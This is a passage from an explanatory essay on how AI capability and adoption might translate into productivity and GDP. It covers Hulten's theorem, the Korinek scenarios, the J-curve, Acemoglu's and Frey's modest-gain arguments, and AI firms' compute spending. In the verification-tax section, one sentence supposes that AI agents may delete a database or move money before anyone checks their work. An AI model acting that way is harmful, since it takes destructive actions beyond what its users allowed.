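A planner can allow for both by splitting the diffusion share into breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI, and depth is the share of suitable instances for which those firms use it. The Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure gives a breadth of 0.32, so a diffusion share of 0.10 implies a depth of about 0.31. Suppose that breadth rises to 0.9 by 2030:

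- If depth stays at 0.31, the diffusion share reaches 0.28.
- If depth grows at the pace of factory electrification, it reaches 0.43, and the diffusion share is about 0.39.
- For a diffusion share of 0.6, depth has to more than double, to 0.67.

Quick first use could therefore push AI adoption past the slowest scenario without much reorganisation, but not as far as the fastest. Even assuming a constant depth of use may be optimistic, because new users tend to start small, as the corn farmers did.

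Another difficulty with the fastest scenario is that it requires people to adopt AI quickly for newly suitable tasks. The affected share grows from 0.14 to 0.5 by 2030 and the diffusion share reaches 0.6, so AI would be involved in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all work. Even if people used AI in every instance of the original 14%, they would also have to use it in 44% of the instances that became suitable only after mid-2026. Some of those tasks would have been suitable for just a few months.

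A higher starting affected share does not make the scenario easier. If AI could already help with half of all work in mid-2026, the diffusion share at that time was only 0.028. Reaching 0.6 by the start of 2030 would take a slope of 1.13, which is steeper than the slope for a corn district that switched in four years.

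## Turning capability and adoption into economic output

If people used AI for 30% of all work, output could rise a little or a lot, depending on how much time each use saved. A lawyer who uses AI to finish a day's research in an hour can spend the rest of the day on other cases, but saves no time if checking the result takes the rest of the day. A planner therefore needs the gain per task as well as the affected share and the diffusion share, and a rule for combining the three.

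### Hulten's theorem

The usual rule comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one activity becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by the percentage saved times the activity's size relative to GDP. For example, if legal research costs 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. Roughly speaking, the time lawyers save goes to other work, where it is worth about what they are paid.

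Under the theorem, the effect of a small change on output in a competitive economy depends only on the size of the activity. David Baqaee, an economist who has extended the theorem, explains in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021) that this is surprising because one would expect the effect to depend on who buys from whom, how easily customers can find substitutes and how quickly workers can change jobs.

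AI may not meet either condition. A fast scenario involves large changes, and many firms charge well above cost. When they do, productivity also changes as business moves between firms. Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi attribute about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2014 to better allocation of resources across firms. If AI helped the best-run law firms take clients from the rest, a calculation based on Hulten's theorem would miss that part of the gain.

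### The rule for AI

Korinek and colleagues apply the theorem to all the tasks that AI affects:

TFP gain ≈ *s* × *m* × *d* × *a*

- *s* is labour's share of national income, 0.6. It is needed because *m* covers only the tasks that labour performs.
- *m* is the affected share and *d* the diffusion share.
- *a* is the gain per task, the fall in unit cost in logarithms. A value of 0.45 means that the cost falls by 36%.

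The result is also in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when small. The paper's mid-2026 values of 0.14 for *m*, 0.10 for *d* and 0.30 to 0.45 for *a* imply that AI has so far raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.4%. This fits the Federal Reserve economists' judgement that the effect has been small.

The gain per task is partly a judgement. Korinek and colleagues based their starting values on field trials and firms at the forefront of AI use. An estimate based on conversations with Claude was 1.6, about four times as large as theirs. A saving measured within a conversation can leave out the time people spend preparing the question and checking the answer.

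### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from an AI company's institute, attach no probabilities to their scenarios. McCrory calls the scenarios "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The results below compare each scenario with a path without AI, in which GDP grows 2% a year and unemployment is 3.8%.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
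|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share, *m* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion share, *d* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task, *a* | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

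The modest scenario adds about ten months of ordinary growth, slightly more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate. Anthropic's summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, compares this scenario's impact to the internet's. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7% the United States reached in 1999, its best year of the dot-com boom. The extreme scenario has no precedent. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so weak results before then would not rule out the substantial or extreme scenario.

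GDP rises by more than TFP because the capital stock grows too. A more productive economy has more use for equipment of every kind, and each task that AI fully automates needs machines in place of a worker. In the substantial scenario, this demand raises the net return on capital from 6.5% to 7.0% a year, and investors respond by supplying 13.8% more capital. Since capital earns about 40% of income, that adds about 5.5 points to the 3.1 from TFP. Slightly higher unemployment subtracts half a point. The total of about 8% is close to the 8.3% from the full model.

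The GDP figures therefore depend on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases the capital stock by 3%. If the increase were only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21.3% above the no-AI path. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the old return, GDP would be 43.3% above that path.

They also depend on whether AI replaces or assists workers, a distinction that doesn't affect TFP under Hulten's rule. In the substantial scenario, AI performs three quarters of its tasks without a worker. If it only assisted workers, the model's equations would give a GDP gain of about 4.6% instead of 8.9%, ignoring unemployment in both cases.

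A large rise in GDP need not raise pay. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5% above the no-AI path, while capital income is 81% above it.

### Separating capability from diffusion

Korinek and colleagues raise all three inputs together, so their scenarios do not show what happens when AI becomes highly capable but few people use it. We can use the rule to calculate that case. In the table below, capability means *m* and *a* together. The first three rows use the paper's scenarios, and the last two are new calculations that recombine its inputs.

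| Capability | Diffusion | Work done with AI (*m* × *d*) | TFP gain from the rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Modest | 4% | 0.7% | Paper's inputs |
| Substantial | Substantial | 12% | 3.2% | Paper's inputs |
| Extreme | Extreme | 30% | 14.4% | Paper's inputs |
| Extreme | Modest | 10% | 4.8% | Own recombination |
| Modest | Extreme | 12% | 2.2% | Own recombination |

Lowering diffusion to its modest level cuts the extreme scenario's TFP gain by two thirds, while lowering capability instead cuts it by 85%. Starting from the modest scenario, raising diffusion alone adds 1.4 points and raising capability alone adds 4.1. Raising both adds 13.7 points, more than twice the sum, because the effects of capability and diffusion multiply. If nobody uses it, even amazing AI has no economic impact, as Korinek remarks in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

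Capability looks more important than diffusion here only because it covers two of the inputs. If a planner starts from the modest scenario and moves only one input to its extreme value, the TFP gain is 1.8% for *m*, 1.9% for *a* and 2.2% for *d*.

The gain per task may also depend on more than capability. A firm that adds a strong model to its old procedures may gain less than one that reorganises, as happened when factories adopted electric motors. If slow reorganisation held *a* to 0.45 instead of 0.80, extreme capability with modest diffusion would raise TFP by only 2.7%.

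The two mixed cases are closer in GDP than in TFP. If we assume the substantial scenario's degree of automation and ignore unemployment, the model's equations give a GDP gain of about 9% for extreme capability with modest diffusion and about 8% for modest capability with extreme diffusion. The second case needs slightly more capital because machines take over more of the work, even though each use saves less. This suggests that an owner of computing capacity could do as well from widely used AI of modest capability as from highly capable AI that few people use, although the model does not distinguish computing from other capital.

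### Tasks that hold each other back

Hulten's theorem weights every cost saving by the task's initial share of spending. But as a task gets cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further savings matter less. This happens when tasks are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution below one), such as code and human review. Similarly, a client still needs someone to negotiate a contract even if drafting it costs almost nothing.

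Baqaee compares electricity with Walmart, each of which has sales of roughly 3% of American GDP. Under Hulten's theorem, a small change in either is equally important. But a large power failure would do far more damage than a similar failure at Walmart, because people could shop elsewhere but could not easily do without power. For the same reason, much cheaper power would help less than its cost saving suggests, since other things would soon be in short supply.

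Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 and account for it in their exact solution. This makes little difference in the substantial scenario, but in the extreme scenario it reduces AI's direct effect on TFP from 0.144 to 0.122 in logarithms.

The effect is much stronger when AI is very capable but few people use it. Suppose AI did only 10% of labour's work, but did it for free. The simple rule would give an infinite gain. The formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives a TFP gain of about 13%, roughly the same as in the extreme scenario, where AI does 30% of the work at a little under half the old cost. Once AI is good enough, further improvement adds little unless people use it for more of their work.

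The elasticity is uncertain, and some estimates are above one. If it is above one, spending would shift towards the cheaper tasks and the gain would exceed the simple rule's estimate. The model also applies an elasticity of 0.5 to two instances of the same task, such as a contract review done with AI and one done without. Clients may see those as nearly interchangeable, so the model may understate how much business would move to the cheaper firm.

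*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Alex Imas, points out that tasks done without AI may take longer if firms have not adapted them to its output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, code piled up waiting for review. Measuring the gain per task only where people use AI would miss these delays.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work takes time and money, and official statistics may record the cost years before the benefit. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that the statistics therefore understate the benefits of a new general-purpose technology at first and overstate them later.

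Suppose ten of the law firm's 200 lawyers spend a year redesigning how it does research. The new method is a lasting asset, but the accounts usually don't count it as output, as they would a new office building. The firm's measured output falls by about 5% while its hours stay the same, so its productivity seems to fall. Later, the method helps the firm produce more, but the accounts don't count it as an input either, so they attribute too much of the increase to productivity. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises in a J shape.

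Even a little reorganisation could hide a small productivity gain. If firms across the economy moved 1% of their labour to redesign and training, measured TFP would fall by about 0.6%. That would cancel nearly all of the measured gain in the modest scenario, but very little of it in the extreme one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that the accounts miss. For example, each dollar of recorded research and development came with roughly another dollar of hidden assets. After adjusting for such assets, they estimated that American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for much of the difference, and the effect of AI was still small.

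These differences in level are large, but the gap widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. Labour productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points after the 1995–2004 boom, so hidden investment can explain only a small part of that slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge rival explanations, including Robert Gordon's view that optimism about recent technology is unfounded. Their method also relies on investors valuing companies correctly, so during an AI boom it would count any overvaluation as hidden investment.

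Factories provide more direct evidence. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of manufacturers, conducted with the Census Bureau, about 2017 and 2021. At first, plants that used more AI were less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in the paper's index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A method meant to isolate the causal effect gave a loss of about 44%, but only for plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had enough AI expertise. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster on average, especially the younger ones.

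However, McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to real disruption as well as mismeasurement. AI users held more unfinished goods and bought more robots. At older plants, abandoning management practices that had worked well explained about half of the loss. Customers whose output has really fallen have less money to pay for AI. The data predate ChatGPT and concern industrial systems, so office work may follow a different path.

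### Is the United States on the curve?

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the optimistic view that the country is moving into the J-curve's "harvest phase", but Chad Syverson, one of the economists who proposed the curve, thinks it is too early to place AI on it. In an August essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), he notes that labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. But the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. Industries that use more AI have tended to improve more, though the pattern is weak enough to be chance. Syverson also says that the period when productivity is understated can last well over a decade.

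Philip Luck is more sceptical in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. After adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024. The number of surplus workers firms had kept during the pandemic was a better predictor of where they cut back on labour. Luck also rejects the comparison with the early years of the personal computer, because total hours worked were rising then and are falling now.

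Luck's findings are good evidence that no large AI boom has arrived so far. They cannot rule out the effect of 0.25% to 0.4% that Hulten's rule gives for mid-2026, because an effect that small could not be distinguished from noise in industry data.

The J-curve makes the debate harder to settle because low measured productivity fits both a useful technology in its early years and one that does little. *Ten Reasons Why We Won't See Productivity Improvements from GenAI* reasonably asks how long we need to wait. Better evidence would come from measuring the hidden investment, such as staff time spent on retraining and redesign, and from checking whether early adopters later outperform similar firms. A planner who uses the J-curve to explain weak productivity should be able to point to some of that investment.

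### Faster research and financial disruption

AI could also raise output by speeding up research. In Korinek and colleagues' model, research receives a fixed share of GDP, so a richer economy spends more on it. But new ideas get harder to find and take years to accumulate, so even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% above its no-AI path in 2030. If the extra research continued at that level, the stock would eventually be about 10% above that path.

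Korinek and colleagues call these research effects "likely a lower bound". In their model, better ideas do not improve AI itself, so self-improvement can enter only through the assumed input values. A planner who expects AI to speed up AI research should therefore raise *m* and *a* in the years when that would happen. The diffusion share would still limit the effect on output, as it does for any other capability improvement.

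The model also leaves out financial disruption. In it, investors supply more capital whenever the return rises, and no borrower defaults. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) includes a scenario in which firms borrow to make large bets on AI, as a "cautionary tale of animal spirits". If lenders withdrew after such bets failed, the economy could lose much of the extra capital that accounts for more than half of the GDP gain in the substantial scenario. Job losses could make matters worse by reducing spending. The model leaves out that effect too, even in the extreme scenario, where nearly 12% of workers are unemployed.

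## Writing a scenario in which AI matters but slowly

A slow-but-real scenario describes a future in which AI has large effects that take many years to arrive. It is the hardest kind to write well because readers can easily confuse it with scenarios in which AI has no effect or fails. Its growth figures for the first few years look much like those of a world without AI. If investors lose money during those years, people may conclude that the technology has failed, even though a product can ruin its backers and still change how everyone works.

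Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described three AI scenarios in a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). One is a bust in which technical progress reaches a limit. According to *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* (Gioino, 2026), AI still becomes as common as email or smartphones in this scenario, and the main danger moves from the labour market to the financial sector.

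A planner who has written one scenario of rapid change and one of no change may create a slow scenario by averaging the two, with numbers that no particular cause would produce. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. The midpoint, about 15 points, would still be explosive growth. The essay warns against averaging the extremes because the forecasters disagree about how AI affects the economy, and only some of them can be right.

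### A plateau or a backlog

AI's effects can arrive slowly because of the technology or because of the people using it. In a *plateau*, models stop improving much and adoption catches up with them. In a *backlog*, models keep improving quickly and institutions take decades to adopt them, as in a longer version of the IMF's baseline.

Growth statistics might not distinguish the plateau from the backlog. Suppose that by 2036 AI can help with 20% of all work in the plateau, and people use it for 60% of that. In the backlog, AI can help with 60% of all work, and people use it for 20% of that. In both cases people do 12% of all work with AI, and if each use saves the same amount, output rises equally. But AI could help with another 8% of all work in the plateau and another 48% in the backlog.

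| | Plateau | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Losses level off once firms have adopted what works | Rules protect jobs that AI could already do |
| Prices | Savings reach customers as most firms adopt the same tools | Prices fall in open markets and stay high in protected ones |
| Unused potential | Shrinks | Can grow for years |
| Later sudden change | Needs a technical breakthrough | Needs only new rules, prices or habits |

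In a plateau, a law student can see which tasks AI does and train for the others. In Barr's gradual scenario, many workers retrain and the economy avoids "large and widespread joblessness" (quoted in Axios' *Fed governor Barr*, 2026). This fits a plateau better than a backlog, because retraining helps only if AI remains unable to do the new job. In a backlog, a lawyer may keep her job mainly because a court requires her signature. Employment figures would stay steady even as more people kept their jobs mainly because of such requirements.

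Prices would also differ. In a plateau, law firms that all own the same research tool would have to compete on price. In a backlog, software and translation might become very cheap while hospitals and law firms, which cannot use AI as freely, charge as much as before. Spending would then shift towards the protected sectors. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it would hold down productivity growth in the whole economy.

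Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) is named after a term for unused potential. In the example's backlog, this overhang is four times as large as the share of work done with AI. If a change in the law doubled the diffusion share to 40%, AI's share of work would rise from 12% to 24% without any new invention. In the plateau, even full adoption would raise it only to 20%. A breakthrough could still end a plateau abruptly, since firms would already have connected their data and trained their staff. The newsletter essay *The pause before the gale* describes slow early change as possibly a transitional stage.

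A writer who describes a plateau has to explain why progress stops. Barr suggests that developers could run out of training data, electricity or capital, but none of these had stopped progress by late 2026. A writer who describes a backlog has to explain why new competitors don't take business from slow firms. In one experiment, start-ups that received training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as those that did not. If such advantages are common, only obstacles that also apply to newcomers, such as licensing, could hold adoption back for decades.

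### Who expects slow change

The Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sorts commentators into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, and the "excited" expect it to create more work than it eliminates. The "patient" expect AI to displace and assist workers gradually, over several decades or longer.

Tawil attributes the patient view to three gaps. The capabilities gap is that models fail at long, complex tasks and do not learn from experience as people do. The reliability gap is that even a model that is right 99% of the time may need someone to check all its work. The adoption gap is the time organisations need to reorganise, train people and settle who is liable for mistakes.

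The first gap implies a plateau if researchers cannot close it, and the third implies a backlog. Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think further progress needs fundamentally new ideas, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on adoption. Academic economists in a survey Tawil cites also lean towards a backlog, since on average they expected much better AI by 2030 but not dramatically different economic outcomes. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whom Tawil also counts as patient, doubt that AI will make people's jobs easier at all, so a scenario based on their view would be one of failure.

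The evidence for the capabilities gap has become outdated fastest. In March 2026, the best AI system matched human professionals on only 4.17% of the multi-day freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but models can now complete much longer tasks than they could then. The adoption gap does not depend on any particular model, so a slow scenario written in late 2026 has stronger evidence behind it if it assumes that adoption lags behind capability than if it assumes that capability stops improving.

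### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known economic case for modest gains is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It uses Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI will raise American TFP over ten years, in four steps:

1. AI could affect tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy.
2. Automating them would be profitable within the decade for about 23% of that share. This leaves 4.6% of the economy's tasks.
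3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, an average from early experiments with call-centre workers and professional writers.
4. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the tasks, so the saving on their total cost is about 15%.

Multiplying the four inputs gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7% over the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowers this to about 0.55% because the early experiments studied "easy" tasks, which have a clear measure of success. "Hard" tasks, such as diagnosing a cough, depend on context, and nobody may know for some time whether the worker did them well. The corresponding increase in GDP is 1% to 1.5%.

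At least two of these inputs are now out of date. The 19.9% rests on ratings of what language models could do in early 2023, and the 27% comes from similarly old models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do professional tasks alone or with one of 13 models. Those with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, mostly by finishing faster. An 81% gain in speed would save about 45% of labour time, well above Acemoglu's 27%.

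Merali also found that each year of model progress cut task time by another 8%. Projecting this to the middle of the decade gives a productivity boost of 175%, and putting that into Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of about 20%. But Merali's calculation also differs from Acemoglu's by using the productivity boost where the formula calls for the cost saving. That saving can be at most 64%, because a worker who is 175% more productive needs 64% less time. The calculation also leaves out the 23% filter for profitability.

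| Inputs | Gain over ten years | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.7% | Acemoglu |
| Merali's, with a boost of 175% | 19.9% | Merali |
| A cost saving of 64% instead of the boost | 7.2% | Own calculation |
| The same, with half of the exposed tasks profitable | 3.6% | Own calculation |
| The same, with 23% of the exposed tasks profitable | 1.7% | Own calculation |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the filter. Acemoglu took his figure of 23% from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom system. A general language model needs less preparation, and the price of using one has fallen quickly, so 23% now looks too low. But firms also pay for checking and integration, so 100% would be too high. Merali in effect uses that figure by treating the models' running costs as negligible.

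Acemoglu has kept to his estimate. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said in June that most research on AI and productivity still covers easy, well-defined tasks, and that very large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence. The tasks in Merali's study took only 26 minutes on average. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the gain in pay was too small to distinguish from zero. However, participants had only a basic chatbot, and current agents are much better at such work.

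The estimate also leaves out new tasks, which Acemoglu considers the real way for AI to complement people. Its main prediction about use has held up better than its assumptions about capability. The starting values in Korinek and colleagues' model imply that people did about 1.4% of the economy's work with AI in mid-2026, still well below the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected within ten years.

### Frey's verification tax

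In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) gives a different reason to expect modest gains. He argues that computers mainly made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information. A document online was the same as the one in the library, and a spreadsheet did the same arithmetic people had done by hand. AI, however, writes the document itself and can make plausible mistakes, so checking its work takes the same expertise that it was supposed to replace.

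Frey calls the time spent checking AI output the "verification tax". The net saving is the time AI saves on drafting minus this checking time. Suppose a legal memo takes ten hours to write without AI. If AI drafts it instantly but a lawyer needs four hours to check it, the firm saves six hours, and a faster model cannot save any more. Errors by AI agents can do more harm, because an agent can delete a database or move money before anyone checks its work.

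As evidence, Frey contrasts a study in which an AI assistant raised customer-support workers' productivity by about 14% with one in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI on their own open-source projects. The support workers' problems were standard and the answers easy to judge. He also cites the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a motion with invented citations that opposing lawyers found. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue more generally that as the cost of doing work falls, people's capacity to verify it becomes the main limit on growth, and unchecked output builds up as hidden debt while measured activity rises.

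The programming result is out of date. METR (2026), which ran the original trial, repeated it from August 2025 with newer tools. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The reduction for 47 new developers was 4%. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit because 30% to 50% of developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. It also calls the data very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown.

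AI can also do some of the checking, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but they regard that company as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. Code is also easier to test than a legal argument, and Frey accepts that AI can speed up work when errors do little harm and are easy to detect.

Human review does not always improve AI output. In Merali's experiment, the strongest models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks, while people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used. People improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. The graders judged general quality, so this doesn't show that a lawyer can stop checking citations, but it suggests that some of the time people spend reviewing AI output goes to unnecessary changes.

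Frey's proposed remedy is "verification infrastructure", such as audit trails, standards of due diligence and insurance. He expects these to arrive more slowly than new models, so his argument mainly supports a backlog. His argument also allows for substantial gains. The computer revolution raised productivity growth to about 3% a year, and AI could matter without matching that.

### Small differences over 25 years

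In the modest scenario that Korinek and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, the economy grows by 2.4% in 2029 instead of 2.0%. A difference of 0.4 points is negligible in any one year and well within the range of ordinary revisions to the statistics. If it lasts for 25 years, the economy becomes about 10% larger than it would have been:

(1.024 / 1.020)²⁵ ≈ 1.103

An economy that starts at 100 reaches 164 at the lower rate and 181 at the higher one, a difference of about 10%. The size of this gap depends on how long the faster growth lasts. If growth returns to 2.0% after ten years, the economy stays only 4% larger. Technologies such as electricity eventually stopped raising the growth rate, so a writer who wants the full 10% has to explain what keeps the extra growth going, such as a steady supply of tasks becoming suitable for AI.

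A small average change can also hide large changes in particular occupations or towns. Copywriters make up about 0.17% of the American workforce, so AI could eliminate the whole occupation with almost no visible effect on total employment. If call centres employ 1% of a country's workers but 10% of one town's, halving their staff would eliminate 0.5% of the country's jobs and 5% of the town's.

Age groups may diverge too. Tawil cites a Stanford study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others, though other researchers dispute that AI was the cause. Brookings (2026) reports OECD findings that gaps in adoption between firms are widening, mostly because the leaders are pulling ahead. About 90% of the firms in an international survey reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over three years, but the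 effects at the other 10% could have been large.

### A checklist for slow scenarios

A reader can judge a slow-but-real scenario by asking five questions:

1. **Which obstacles make it slow?** The scenario should say who is holding back and whether a better model would change their minds. Frey's argument does this well, but "institutions take time" does not.
2. **What happens by which date?** A path might have people using AI for 20% of suitable work in 2030 and 50% by the end of 2035. Acemoglu gives a total for ten years without the steps in between, so it would be hard to tell in year four whether his estimate was on course.
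3. **Who gains and who loses?** The answer should name occupations, regions and kinds of firm. In a backlog it should also cover people whose jobs depend on a rule that could change.
4. **What do investors do while they wait?** In a plateau, they can stop paying for ever larger models but still have to find customers for the data centres they own. In a backlog, someone has to keep funding better models for years before most customers use them. A scenario with decades of rapid progress and little revenue needs to say who that is.
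5. **What would end the slow period?** For a plateau, the answer might be a model that learns on the job. For a backlog, it might be a court that accepts filings no lawyer has checked, or an insurer that covers them. The scenario should also say how quickly use would rise afterwards, since people who planned for gradual change may have little time to adjust.

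## When the money is spent and when it comes back

If institutions take decades to use what AI can do, someone has to pay for the models and data centres in the meantime. Companies fix most of the payment dates before they know how quickly customers will arrive. The money goes out and comes back in four steps:

1. **Order.** An AI company reserves computing capacity one to two years before it needs it, because suppliers take about that long to build a data centre. (The appliedAI Institute's estimate of two to four years starts earlier, from the decision to build.)
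2. **Commitment.** The company signs a compute commitment, often with minimum payments.
3. **Income.** Customers start to pay. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, puts the delay between capex and the revenue it earns at 18 to 24 months.
4. **Replacement.** After perhaps five or six years, the chips have worn out or newer ones do the same work for less.

A customer who arrives in year seven will need new chips, so that customer's money does nothing for whoever paid for the first set.

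### Amodei on buying compute

In their February interview, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing capacity if such powerful AI was so close. Amodei answered that revenue might lag behind the technology, and he gave figures to show what a delay could cost.

Amodei's figures start from Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is the current pace projected over a full year. It had grown about tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years of the same growth would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To serve that demand, Anthropic would have to order in advance $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company.

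He added that growth a year late, or fivefold growth instead of tenfold, would also bankrupt a firm that had bought for the faster path. His starting figure gives these results:

| Growth from $10 billion | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Share of a $1 trillion annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | 100% |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |
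| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | 25% |

Even on the fivefold path, which multiplies revenue by 25 in two years, the firm would be unable to pay. Amodei therefore bought enough compute to serve hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, not trillions. He accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away if growth was fast, and might still have bought too much if it was slow. He had said in December 2025 that the company plans around a slow-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This means it tries to order what it could pay for in about nine cases out of ten.

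Patel objected that computing capacity running such capable AI would never have to sit idle. If drug companies or banks were slow to buy, the firm that owned the capacity could have the AI start its own companies or work on better AI. Amodei agreed that this would bring some gain but said the firm could go bankrupt first. His answer is convincing for any project that would take longer to earn money than the firm's cash would last. An AI-designed drug, for example, earns nothing until it has passed its trials.

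Amodei also said that an AI company's profit depends largely on how well it predicted demand. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing. Half of the computing serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes to research, and the company makes $50 billion. If only half the expected customers came, revenue would be $75 billion and the company would lose $25 billion, though it would have more computing left for research. One year's profit or loss is therefore weak evidence of whether the business is viable.

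### A worked example

Suppose a firm has revenue of 10 today and expects it to triple every year, to 30 in year one and 90 in year two. It must decide now how much to spend each year on computing, starting in year two. Spending 60 a year would buy enough computing to serve revenue of 90, so spending only 30 would cap revenue at 45.

| Result in year two | Order of 60 | Order of 30 |
|---|---|---|
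| Growth on schedule | Revenue 90, surplus 30 | Revenue 45, surplus 15 |
| Growth one year late | Revenue 30, shortfall 30 | Revenue 30, breaks even |

If growth comes a year late, the firm with the larger order is short by 30, which is three times today's revenue. The same 90 still arrives, but a year later.

Let *p* be the probability that growth is on schedule. Ignoring other costs and later years, the larger order has an expected surplus of 30*p* − 30(1 − *p*), and the smaller one of 15*p*. The larger order is better only if

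60*p* − 30 > 15*p*

which means that *p* has to be above two thirds. Between one half and two thirds, the larger order still makes money on average, but the smaller one makes more. A manager who asked only whether the larger order was likely to pay would order too much.

Counting later years changes the answer. Suppose the contract lasts five years and revenue stays at 90 once it reaches that level. The larger order then earns a total of 150 if growth is on schedule and 90 if it is late, while the smaller order earns 75 or 60. The larger order is now better in both cases, but only for a firm that can find 30 in year two. A firm with reserves of 20 fails that year, and another company may buy its data centre cheaply and serve the customers when they come. If the firm can instead start with the smaller order and add the other 30 in time for year three, the two plans differ only in year two,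 and the two-thirds rule applies again.

The shortfall grows faster than the delay. If growth is two years late, revenue is 10 in year two and 30 in year three, leaving shortfalls of 50 and 30. The total is 80, compared with 30 for a one-year delay.

The firm also loses part of the value of the chips it has bought. Revenue of 30 requires only 20 of the 60 it ordered, so two thirds of its chips sit idle. A chip with a five-year life loses a fifth of that life in one idle year. If newer chips push rents down each year, it loses more than a fifth of its lifetime earnings, because the idle first year would have earned the most.

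### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic had to disclose its commitments before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter and future spending commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An amendment on 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, but the payments stretch to 2045. The amounts for each period are in the amendment, as EconoTimes reports, and the yearly averages follow from them:

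| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

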